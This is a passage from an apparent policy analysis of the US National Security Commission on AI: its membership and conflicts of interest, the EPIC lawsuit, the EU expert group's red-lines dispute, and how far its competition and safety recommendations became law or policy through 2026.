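Five of the fifteen commissioners came from technology companies, as Bajraktari says, or seven if Darby and Louie count as technology investors. But a conflict of interest doesn't require a majority, and one of the five was the chair. Bajraktari also says that hundreds of companies advised the commission without having a seat on it. This weakens the argument for appointing industry members for their expertise, because a government can get that expertise without giving industry a vote.

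The companies' interests sometimes conflicted. When Catz and Jassy joined the commission, Oracle and Amazon were fighting in court over the Pentagon's cloud programme, as Inside Defense reported. Both could more easily have supported a proposal for the Pentagon to buy more from all the companies than one that favoured a rival. WIRED's article does not identify any recommendation that a commissioner altered to benefit a company. A more plausible concern is that people who have spent their careers building and selling a technology tend to see its wider use as the solution. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, similarly complained that the commission's advice leaned heavily toward deploying AI rather than constraining it.

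### *EPIC v. NSCAI*

EPIC sued for open meetings under the Federal Advisory Committee Act and for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records a federal agency already holds.

EPIC first sought a court order to speed up the release of records. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused in October 2019 because the group had not shown that delay would cause irreparable harm, so NSCAI published its November interim report before releasing any of the documents. In December, however, McFadden ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission. Government lawyers had argued that NSCAI was not an "agency" under the law. McFadden answered that the act covers any "establishment in the executive branch" and that Congress had used almost exactly those words to describe the commission.

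The government then used this defeat to argue against open meetings, claiming that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden ruled against it again in June 2020. He compared NSCAI to Janus, the two-faced Roman god, because it had to look backward by releasing old records on request and forward by opening its future meetings. He rejected the argument that this was too burdensome and ordered the commission to give timely notice of meetings, admit the public and make its records available.

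By then the full National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had met in private at least five times. EPIC counts fourteen releases of documents from the commission between January 2020 and February 2021. The commission said it had released more than 2,500 pages in total. The documents included working-group materials, a draft of its first report, a briefing on best practices for advisory commissions, and emails from Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore. EPIC and the commission settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

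Some of the papers concern the commission's view of privacy. The first release contained emails about a footnote in the 2019 interim report that sharply criticized the EU's data protection law. A later release contained a report on Chinese surveillance that called its consequences "draconian" but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. EPIC presents these as signs that the commission undervalued privacy. But EPIC was the plaintiff, and "a killer application" may only describe why surveillance has helped Chinese AI companies grow.

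The lawsuit was less useful for judging conflicts of interest. It revealed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure, but the commission blacked out the details in the commissioners' forms, so the public still couldn't tell what the working groups' members owned, even though it could see what they had discussed.

### The EU expert group and its red lines

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members from universities, companies, trade associations and civil society. Its first task was to write ethics guidelines. Critics inside and outside the group said industry dominated it. Access Now, a digital rights organization, was one of the few civil society groups with a seat, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl represented DigitalEurope, a lobby association whose 65 large corporate members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and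 Microsoft.

The main dispute was over "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should forbid whatever their benefits, rather than leaving developers to weigh the harms against other goals. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who represented the European University Association in the group, wanted some red lines. In slides for an event at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, about three weeks before the guidelines came out, Metzinger (2019) listed red lines among the things the guidelines should contain, but reported that no non-negotiable ones were left. He also described the guidelines as "strongly industry-dominated".

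Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organizations, said in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* that industry members had played down the risks of AI and that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed from the document. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. A section that Metzinger and others had written on the long-term risks of highly intelligent systems also disappeared.

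When the European Commission presented the guidelines in April, Metzinger called the process "ethical white-washing" in *Ethics washing made in Europe*. Times Higher Education reported that he defined ethics washing at a university conference as cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. He attributed this tactic to companies, though scholars have mostly attributed it to governments.

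Metzinger also objected to the group's guiding idea of "trustworthy AI". An extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* calls the phrase "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. The framing matters because a group that asks whether machines deserve trust would naturally look to technical standards for machines, while a group that asks whether companies or governments deserve trust would naturally look to laws that limit what they may do.

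In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2019), who was outside the group, agreed with the charge and shared Metzinger's disappointment. He was not neutral, because he had worked with Metzinger on text that the group left out.

Metzinger himself gave the best reply, writing that he was not proud of the compromise but that it was "the best in the world on the subject". He thought neither the United States nor China had anything comparable. Daniel Leufer of Access Now said his organization had stayed in the group to push for regulation and red lines, and had openly criticized industry's dominance. Access Now received some funding from technology companies, and Leufer described its position as neither uncritical nor "an anti-tech lobby". If anyone intended the guidelines to prevent regulation, they failed, because the EU went on to ban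 several uses of AI in its AI Act of 2024.

Pachl's and Metzinger's accounts both come from the side that lost the argument, and evidence about members' interests is scarce here too. The European Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data. Some of the group's ethicists later also criticized the Commission itself. After it published its own AI plans in 2020, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh asked in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* whether the ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

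### Party leaders and the US-China commission

The mandate of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) concerns a single rival, so the commission starts from China's progress whenever it takes up AI. A member who thought accidents were the greater danger would have to find a reason to raise them in a report about China.

The appointment rules give party leaders more lasting control than NSCAI's appointers had. Terms last only about two years, so a leader can soon decline to reappoint a member whose views have become unwelcome, whereas NSCAI's commissioners held their seats for the life of the commission. The even split between the parties protects against a partisan report but not against an assumption both parties share, and wariness of China is one of the few positions Republican and Democratic leaders have had in common.

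Members of this commission can also have a business interest in what it recommends. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner when it issued its 2024 report, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI systems to the US military and intelligence agencies. Palantir could expect to benefit from the kind of large federal AI programme the commission recommended that year. Still, Helberg had only one of twelve votes, and his outside job does not explain why the other commissioners agreed.

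### Whether members shape the framing or already share it

NSCAI's membership fits its description of AI as a contest, but the members may not have been the reason for it, because the people who appointed them already saw AI this way. When Congress created the commission, Inside Defense reported that US officials were increasingly worried that China would overtake the United States in AI. The appointers also knew whom they were choosing. Schmidt already chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on AI, and Work had helped start the Pentagon's turn toward AI as deputy secretary. If Schmidt had declined, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee would probably have found someone with similar opinions.

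NSCAI's unanimity makes the members' influence even harder to isolate. Matheny, who had studied existential risk, and Clyburn, who had regulated telecommunications companies, endorsed the same final report as the executives. They may have agreed from the beginning, accepted a compromise, or been persuaded.

A comparison with the European group suggests that having industry members is not enough to make a panel frame AI as a race. Companies were well represented on both panels, and some of the same companies sat on each, yet the European group wrote ethics guidelines while the other panel wrote a strategy for winning. The simplest explanation is that each panel answered the question its mandate posed. The panels also worked in different political systems, and only one was about defence, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

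The dispute over red lines is better evidence that membership matters. The text changed while the mandate and the members stayed the same, and a participant named the person who pressed for the change. If Pachl's account is accurate, a group without DigitalEurope might well have kept the term. A similar test for NSCAI would compare commissioners' beliefs before their appointment with the successive drafts. The papers released to EPIC include a draft of the first report, working-group conclusions and several commissioners' emails.

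## How the National Security Commission on AI got its proposals into law

In September 2021, shortly before it closed, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) announced that Congress had put more than 19 of its recommendations into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2021. Congress was considering more of them for the next year's act, according to *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* (Leishman, 2021). Jordan Tama's theory would have predicted that the commission would change little, because Congress created it, no disaster or scandal prompted it, and its mandate ranged from research funding to the laws of war.

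That is a respectable result for a panel with no sitting legislators. The commission's working method helped a lot, and so did the modest size of most of the proposals Congress accepted.

### Advice in time for the budget

A commission that reports only once depends on Congress writing a suitable bill at that time. NSCAI planned its final report for March 2021, too late for the fiscal 2021 NDAA, so the commissioners decided to publish recommendations every quarter during 2020. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) argued that holding its ideas back for another year would not serve the national interest.

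The March 2020 memo came out just after the president had sent Congress his budget request. Committees were considering authorizations and appropriations for fiscal 2021, and agencies were still spending their fiscal 2020 money. So committee aides could put the memo's proposals in that year's bills, and agencies could shift existing money toward them without waiting for legislation.

The later memos were less well timed. The commission sent Congress 35 more recommendations on 22 July 2020, as MeriTalk reported. The House had passed its version of the NDAA the day before, and the Senate passed its own the day after. Unless the staff had circulated the recommendations earlier, Congress could add them only while negotiators merged the two texts. The 66 recommendations of October came even later. But the commission had another year to run, so it could resubmit any that Congress ignored in 2020.

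Early advice also risked being wrong. In the July memo, NSCAI (2020) conceded that some of the technologies it was planning for did not exist yet and that many of their ethical implications were still hypothetical. To guard against this, the commissioners reserved their final judgments for March 2021, though they said they expected no major changes.

### Draft laws, prices and a unanimous vote

The March 2020 memo had two appendices: draft legislation and a table of the funding the commissioners wanted. The final report included both, as well as draft executive orders. An aide who liked a proposal could start from the commission's wording and didn't have to work out which department should get the money.

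The final report's *Funding Recommendation Table* assigns nearly every item to an agency and gives it a dollar amount, from $1 million for small businesses that take part in international standards work to $32 billion for civilian AI research in fiscal 2026. A note describes all the figures as initial estimates.

In 2020 the commissioners also wrote that their defence proposals generally required only "reprioritizing" within the existing budget, while their proposals for civilian research required Congress to raise agencies' budgets. This made the defence proposals much easier to accept, since the armed services committees could adopt them without asking anyone else for money.

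The commission also had help from inside the government. Departments lent it civilian and military staff, and its executive director, Bajraktari, recalled in *Letter from the Executive Director* that members of Congress and their aides "worked closely with us". Staff on loan from the Pentagon could presumably tell the commission which ideas their superiors would tolerate. These ties also make the commission's influence harder to establish, because some of its recommendations may have started with officials or aides.

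The commissioners unanimously approved the final report on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). In Tama's theory, such agreement is one of the main things that make a panel credible. However, VentureBeat reported that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google abstained on chapters 2 and 11, which dealt with the foundations of military AI and with research funding. They probably abstained because both chapters proposed spending that could benefit cloud companies.

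The commission then spent its last months trying to get the report adopted. In March 2021, Bajraktari told an online event that it had "about six months now to socialize" its proposals and would concentrate on the next NDAA, Defense Daily reported. He hoped for quick action on what he called the low-hanging fruit and wanted the White House and Congress to take ownership of the "big moves". Commission officials had already met the new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, and Lieutenant General Michael Groen, head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Bajraktari hoped Groen would "take the baton" inside the department.

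That month, four commissioners also testified to two House subcommittees. Elise Stefanik, who had helped to create NSCAI, was the senior Republican on one of them. The commissioners said in their *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) that this was no time for "incremental toggles to federal research budgets".

### What Congress accepted in the fiscal 2021 act

The fiscal 2021 NDAA became law on 1 January 2021, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto. *FY21 NDAA Enacted* (Thomas, 2021) summarized the act's science and technology provisions but did not identify who proposed them. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (The Batch, 2021) listed several that Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, attributed to NSCAI. The table pairs some of the commission's March 2020 proposals with provisions on the same subjects.

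| NSCAI's proposal, March 2020 | What Congress enacted | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A steering committee on emerging technology, led by the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a senior intelligence official | A Pentagon steering committee to assess threats from advanced technologies and recommend strategies | Close |
| The head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center should report directly to the secretary of defense | The centre reports to the deputy secretary | Partial |
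| Part-time jobs for professors in government laboratories | Part-time or temporary defence research jobs for academics, with at least ten for faculty in the first year, half of them in AI | Close |
| Questions on computational thinking in the armed forces' aptitude test | An evaluation of recruits' skill in computational thinking | Close |
| A national strategy for microelectronics | New requirements for a microelectronics strategy that Congress had already ordered | Partial |
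| A doubling of civilian AI research funding to $2 billion | A national AI initiative, with research institutes and workforce programmes | Partial |

Some of these provisions are so specific that their match with the commission's proposals is unlikely to be a coincidence, though a match doesn't prove that one text came from the other. For example, far fewer people in Washington were probably asking for a change to the military's aptitude test in 2020 than wanted to beat China in AI.

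Congress adapted the commission's ideas in its provision on the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. NSCAI wanted the centre's director to report to the secretary of defense, but Congress raised the reporting line only to the level below the secretary. The arrangement lasted until 2022, when the Pentagon merged the centre into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

By contrast, the research institutes were under way before the law passed. Thomas notes that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture began awarding grants for them in 2020. The act gave the programme a firmer legal basis, but the commission can't be credited with starting it.

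NSCAI may have helped to revive the State Department's stalled plan for a cyberspace bureau, but it did not originate the plan. The department told Congress in June 2019, a month before NSCAI's initial report, that it intended to create the bureau. Rigler told The Batch that the department formed the bureau in January 2021 in response to NSCAI's concerns, which gives the commission too much credit.

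The 19 recommendations that entered the act were also a small share of what the commission had proposed. The July and October memos contained 101 recommendations and the March memo added more, so fewer than one in five became law. This comparison is slightly unfair to the commission because the October proposals came so late in the year. By its own count, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission got 25 of its 82 recommendations into the same NDAA.

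### The fiscal 2022 act and section 247

President Biden signed the next NDAA on 27 December 2021, almost three months after NSCAI closed. The commission published no comparable tally for that act. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022) describes fourteen provisions that concern AI or related technologies but does not identify which came from NSCAI.

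Two of the fourteen provisions closely resemble requests in the commissioners' testimony. The commissioners had asked the Pentagon to set performance goals for AI, and section 226 required the secretary of defense to set objectives for using AI and the military departments to devise measures of progress. They had also asked for a common digital infrastructure, and section 1531 required a plan for one. Other provisions overlap more loosely with the testimony, including easier contracts for commercial AI companies, a possible pilot programme to share military data, and new federal job categories for software and data specialists. Between two and seven of the fourteen probably reflect the commission's advice, not counting section 247, which mentions the commission by name.

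In section 247, Congress made the Pentagon respond to NSCAI's final report. For each recommendation concerning the department, the secretary of defense had to state whether the department intended to carry it out, and provide either a plan for doing so or an explanation of why it was inadvisable or impractical. The department also had to brief the congressional defense committees on its progress and spending. Congress required at least one report and one briefing a year for fiscal 2022 and 2023.

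This was an unusual advantage for an advisory commission. The Pentagon could reject the commission's proposals, but the law required it to respond and to give reasons that a committee could question. The duty did not cover proposals to the White House, other departments or Congress, which included most of the commission's expensive ones.

The answers were for the defence committees, and Stanford HAI mentions no duty to publish them. Without them, outsiders cannot say how many of NSCAI's recommendations the Pentagon agreed to carry out. Groen gave an early public hint in March 2021, when he welcomed the report but said the department had "a lot of work to do" before it could address some of the recommendations, because it still lacked the right foundations.

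### The claim of 190 laws

The Batch, an AI newsletter, gave a much larger number than 19. Its summary of WIRED's article on the commission's legacy said that lawmakers had written the commission's recommendations into "over 190 laws this year alone".

That can't be right, because well under 190 bills became law in 2021, even counting those left over from the previous Congress that became law in January. The fiscal 2022 NDAA, which the president signed in the last week of December, was the 81st public law of the new Congress.

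The figure of 190 is more plausible as a count of recommendations that Congress or agencies had adopted in some form. Mistakenly writing "laws" instead of "adoptions" would explain the error. Even then, "adopted" would need a definition, as the Solarium commission's yearly grades showed. Rigler's figure of 19 is narrower but easier to interpret because it refers to one law.

### Ten big proposals after two years

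Counting recommendations gives a change to an aptitude test the same weight as a new national research agency. The table instead shows how ten prominent proposals from the commissioners' testimony fared on a rough version of Tama's two-year test.

| Proposal | Position in March 2023 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for chip factories | Congress had appropriated $39 billion | Yes |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies | US rules in force; Japan and the Netherlands preparing theirs | Yes |
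| A national AI research infrastructure | A federal task force had designed one | Partly |
| A National Technology Foundation | The National Science Foundation had a new technology directorate | Partly |
| A US Digital Service Academy | Congress had authorized Pentagon scholarships under a similar name | Partly |
| Civilian AI research funding that doubles every year | Funding was growing slowly | No |
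| A Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president | President Biden had not created one | No |
| A civilian National Digital Reserve Corps | Congress had not created one | No |
| A second National Defense Education Act | Congress had not passed one | No |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | Congress had not passed the reform | No |

By this count, the government had fully adopted two of the ten proposals and partly adopted three. Tama found that commissions without a crisis had, on average, about 31 per cent of their proposals fully adopted. A different choice of ten could easily move NSCAI above or below that average, but its record on big proposals looks fairly ordinary. It is harder to tell whether NSCAI caused even these adoptions.

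### The plan to double research funding every year

The commission's request for civilian AI research funding is the easiest to check because the commission gave a figure for each year. Its funding table lists $2 billion for fiscal 2022, doubling each year to $32 billion in 2026, for a total of $62 billion.

Federal agencies' first consistent count of their AI research, in 2019, showed that they had requested $973 million for civilian AI research in fiscal 2020. The final target was about 33 times that amount. The commission argued that demand had outgrown federal support. In five years, tenure-track positions in computer science had grown by 118 per cent, while federal research funding for the field had risen by 12.7 per cent.

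The commissioners pushed the first step back by a year. In March 2020 they wanted $2 billion for fiscal 2021, and a year later they asked for the same amount for fiscal 2022.

Spending then fell further behind the plan. According to Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, civilian agencies budgeted about $1.7 billion for AI research in fiscal 2022, or 85 per cent of the commission's target, and $1.8 billion in fiscal 2023, or 45 per cent. The target for fiscal 2026 was $32 billion, and Congress never came close to providing that much. It was more than three times the entire budget of the National Science Foundation, which supports research across all the sciences and received roughly $9 billion a year in this period.

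Spending did grow, but the increase gives no sign that the commission raised the total. The Trump administration's budget request of February 2020 had already proposed doubling spending on civilian AI research by 2022, as the commissioners noted. Doubling the $973 million would have produced about $1.95 billion, and actual spending in 2022 was slightly below that. The increase therefore looks like a somewhat slower version of the president's existing plan.

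The commission had little more success with its proposal for a National Technology Foundation, a new agency with a budget that would reach $20 billion in fiscal 2026. In 2022 Congress instead wrote a technology directorate into law inside the existing National Science Foundation, following a bill that Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young had introduced in May 2020.

### Chip subsidies

Chip subsidies are the most expensive NSCAI proposal that Congress adopted. In its final report, the commission recommended at least $15 billion in grants for chip factories and a 40 per cent tax credit for investment in chipmaking, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* (2021). Congress appropriated $39 billion in the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and added a 25 per cent tax credit. It raised the credit to 35 per cent in 2025.

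Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner proposed the chip subsidies before the commission did, introducing the original CHIPS bill in June 2020. Congress authorized the subsidies in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, two months before NSCAI's final report. In March 2020 the commission had asked for a national microelectronics strategy, more research money and new sources of chips for AI, but not for a general subsidy for commercial factories. In its final report, it urged Congress to fund programmes that lawmakers had already authorized.

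The programme had been authorized but still needed an appropriation, which Congress would very probably have made even if NSCAI had never existed. The chip industry wanted the money, and a global shortage had already led both parties to support it. Thomas wrote in March 2021 that there was "considerable bipartisan support" for funding the programme.

The spending has moved more slowly than the legislation did. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not announce its first final award until September 2024, more than two years after the act. By January 2025 it had awarded $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, along with $5.5 billion in loans. Another twelve companies had preliminary agreements, but public records in June 2026 did not show whether any had received a final award.

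In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel, the chipmaker, in return for releasing $8.9 billion in federal funding, and Intel no longer had to meet the construction milestones in its main award. The tax credit applies only to projects that start construction before 31 December 2026, and the CHIPS Act provided money only through fiscal 2026.

### Export controls on chipmaking equipment

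The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, using subsidies to speed up American progress and export controls to slow China's. Samp and Chambliss (2020) listed stronger controls among the main proposals of the July 2020 memo. The final report was more specific and urged the State and Commerce departments to align their controls with those of the Netherlands and Japan, the other main producers of advanced chipmaking machines.

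In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Japan and the Netherlands brought in their own equipment controls in 2023. On their face, these controls carry out the commission's proposal almost exactly.

The strategy predated the commission's report, however. The Trump administration had been pressing the Dutch government since 2018 to stop ASML, a Dutch company, from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The new policy also went beyond what NSCAI had asked for. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

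The commission's influence more likely came through its members. Jason Matheny, one of the fifteen commissioners, joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, so he could argue for the commission's ideas while officials were developing the new policy. Sullivan gave his speech at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had set up to continue the commission's work. These connections show that officials heard the commission's ideas, but not that officials would have acted differently without the commission, because Matheny might well have held the same post and opinions anyway.

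### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource was a plan to give academic researchers access to the computing power and large datasets that only big companies could afford. In March 2020 NSCAI recommended a task force to study it and a pilot programme to test it. John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University were also calling for a similar "national research cloud" that spring.

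Later events fit the commission's advice well. In June 2020, Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich introduced a bill to create the task force. Heinrich had nearly been a commissioner. Congress included the task force in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, nine months after the commission proposed it.

The resource itself took longer. In January 2023 the task force proposed a system that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. NSCAI had asked for only $30 million a year in its funding table to carry out the plan, which suggests that the commissioners greatly underestimated the cost or saw their figure as a start. Congress didn't provide the $2.6 billion. President Biden ordered a pilot in October 2023, and the National Science Foundation opened it in January 2024 with computing time and other help donated by technology companies. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan still described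 a lasting version as something to be built.

The task force is better evidence of the commission's influence than the chip subsidies, though it is a much smaller result. The commission recommended a study by a task force before Congress had considered one, and Congress created the task force within a year. The commission probably shares the credit with the Stanford professors and the universities that supported them.

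### The US Digital Service Academy

The US Digital Service Academy was the most clearly the commission's own of the proposals followed here. NSCAI wanted a new university to train civilian technologists for the government, much as the military academies train officers. It asked for $40 million in its funding table to start the academy, about a thousandth of what Congress later spent on chip factories.

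Congress adopted the name of the commission's proposed academy but only part of the idea. The fiscal 2023 NDAA, which became law in December 2022, set up a Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy. It is a scholarship programme for students at existing universities, who then owe the department a period of work. The Pentagon had run a similar cyber scholarship for about two decades. The programme may give the government some of the specialists the commission wanted, but Congress did not create a new university or a general supply of technologists for civilian agencies.

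A scholarship program can start with a few students and existing courses, but a university needs a campus, a faculty, accreditation and annual funding beyond the initial $40 million. It would also compete for students with universities in the districts of many members of Congress.

### What explains the pattern

NSCAI surely benefited from having a yearly bill that was almost certain to pass, which a commission on housing or pensions does not have. The bill also carried recommendations from the Solarium commission. WisPolitics lists a new national cyber director among those in the fiscal 2021 act.

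But a bill that must pass attracts far more proposals than it can hold. In 2021 one or both chambers debated requiring women to register for the draft, but the final act left the requirement out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act*. The year before, negotiators had dropped a plan for graduate traineeships and told the Pentagon to study alternatives. NSCAI's provisions became law because they were in the NDAA, but somebody first had to choose them. The commission's access probably helped, since Adam Smith and Jim Inhofe, who led the negotiations on the final text in November 2020, had each picked one of its members.

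Agreement about China best explains the chip subsidies and export controls, which had powerful supporters outside the commission and went beyond its requests. It explains the fate of the other proposals less well. The commissioners justified almost everything they proposed as a way to compete with China, including the research money, the immigration reform and the new council. Congress shared their concern but left most of these undone.

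Cost more reliably distinguishes the proposals that succeeded from those that failed. Most of the proposals that entered the fiscal 2021 act reorganized offices, changed hiring rules or ordered studies, and the commissioners had said their defence proposals could fit within existing budgets. Their large spending requests mostly failed unless an industry was lobbying for the same thing.

But price can't be the whole explanation, because the Technology Competitiveness Council would have cost only $2 million a year and President Biden did not create it. It would have sat under the vice president and taken authority from the president's advisers on security, science and the economy. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center also did not rise as high as the commission wanted, although changing its reporting line would have cost almost nothing. Tama expects this resistance when no crisis makes the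 existing arrangement embarrassing to defend. Congress accepted the commission's advice most easily when it required little money and took little power from anyone.

The best evidence of the commission's influence is therefore in provisions that few people noticed, such as the aptitude test, the part-time jobs for professors and the steering committee. No obvious lobby was asking for them, and they became law within a year of the commission's memo, in much the form it had suggested. The task force on research computing is similar evidence, though Stanford deserves some of the credit. On chip subsidies and export controls, the commission backed policies that were already gaining support. Interviews with the committee aides who drafted the 2020 bill, like those Tama conducted for his case studies, could show whether the small provisions really began with NSCAI or with officials who found the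 commission a useful sponsor.

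## What happened to the same commission's safety recommendations

NSCAI also gave the government a good deal of safety advice, which allows a fairly controlled comparison with its advice on competing with China. The same fifteen commissioners delivered both to the same president and Congress on the same day. If the safety advice fared worse, the reason can't be a weaker sponsor, less prominent members or a later date.

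The final report's main safety recommendations concerned human control over nuclear weapons, talks with Russia and China about military AI, better testing, and protection of privacy and civil liberties. At a hearing in March 2021, James Langevin, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on military cyber and technology policy, singled out the advice on ethics as "crucial", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021).

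### Human control over nuclear weapons

NSCAI's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* recommended that the Pentagon declare in its next Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It also called on the government to press Russia and China for matching pledges. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, called this one of the commission's most dramatic recommendations.

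The commissioners' argument used the prisoner's dilemma, a model in which two sides can each make a sensible choice and both end up worse off. A country that fears a sudden machine-launched attack may automate its own launch decision to respond in time, although both countries would be safer if neither did. The commissioners thought that pledges could reduce this fear even though nobody could verify them. They still wanted AI to help with early warning.

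The Pentagon did what the commission asked. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Congress wrote a similar principle into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025.

China took longer to agree. On 16 November 2024, more than three and a half years after the commission reported, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not join them.

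The close match between the request and the 2022 review suggests that the commission had some influence. But the commissioners themselves described human control as existing US policy, so the Pentagon gave up nothing by restating it. The idea could also have reached the government in other ways. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had made similar proposals in a January 2021 paper that the commissioners cited, and Horowitz began working on emerging military technology at the Pentagon in 2022.

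### The argument over banning autonomous weapons

The commissioners opposed a global treaty against autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Verification would require foreign inspectors to examine the code inside weapons at short notice, which NSCAI thought states would refuse. It also thought promises from Russia and China "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly restrict countries that obey international law. If US allies joined without the United States, US and allied forces would also find it harder to fight together.

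The commissioners expected well-designed autonomous weapons to save civilian lives. They cited a study of the war in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualty incidents caused by US forces to misidentified targets. In their view, a commander who authorizes an attack remains accountable even if a machine completes the later steps.

Supporters of a ban disagreed with the commission on nearly every point. An article on the legal site Just Security accepted the commission's warnings about unintended escalation but argued that adding AI to autonomous weapons increases the risk to civilians. Campaigners also say it is unfair to hold a commander responsible for a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict. They point out that negotiators can settle definitions during treaty talks, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008. They also argue that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable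 even among countries that never sign. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the 1997 landmine treaty, yet the legal trade in anti-personnel mines largely disappeared.

The landmine example has become less helpful to them. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because they felt threatened by Russia, which had never joined it. Their situation resembles the one the commission worried about, in which only one side observes a ban.

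The commission's objection about verification is weaker, because it also recommended nuclear pledges that nobody could verify. The main difference is what the United States would have given up, since it wanted autonomous weapons but had no wish to automate nuclear launches. A country that secretly automated its nuclear launches would also endanger itself, while one that cheated on a weapons ban might gain an advantage in battle. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* notes that the commissioners rejected a treaty even though they warned that unchecked use of these weapons could escalate a conflict.

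### Talks with Russia and China

The commissioners feared that AI would speed up warfare and leave commanders less time to calm a crisis. They wanted the United States to raise the problem in its existing security talks with Russia and to start equivalent talks with China, which had resisted such talks for nearly a decade. They hoped the three countries might eventually agree on rules for autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent dangerous incidents between the two navies. They also proposed "automated escalation tripwires", which would prevent systems from escalating a conflict in certain situations without human intervention.

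The United States and Russia held several rounds of strategic talks in 2021 and early 2022, but Washington suspended them after Russia invaded Ukraine. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. No second round followed before Biden left office.

President Donald Trump's administration revived the contacts with China. In September 2026, Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that after a summit in Washington that month, the two governments announced an AI dialogue for November, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and faster work on crisis communications between their armed forces. They also planned to share methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct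 Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Testing was one of the subjects NSCAI had wanted the United States to raise with China.

Much of this was not put into practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

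Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would cover far more than the 2024 nuclear statement. But this is an American official's account of a conversation, and neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

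Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, was also in Shenzhen. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the text published by Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. They also affirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought, repeating a vow Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made 41 years earlier (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

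NSCAI probably deserves little credit for the contacts of 2026. They came more than five years after its report, when AI was much more capable and both governments had new reasons to worry about it. The incident channel also concerns AI models in general, while the commission was thinking about weapons, so the planned work on military crisis communications is closer to what it had in mind.

### Testing military AI

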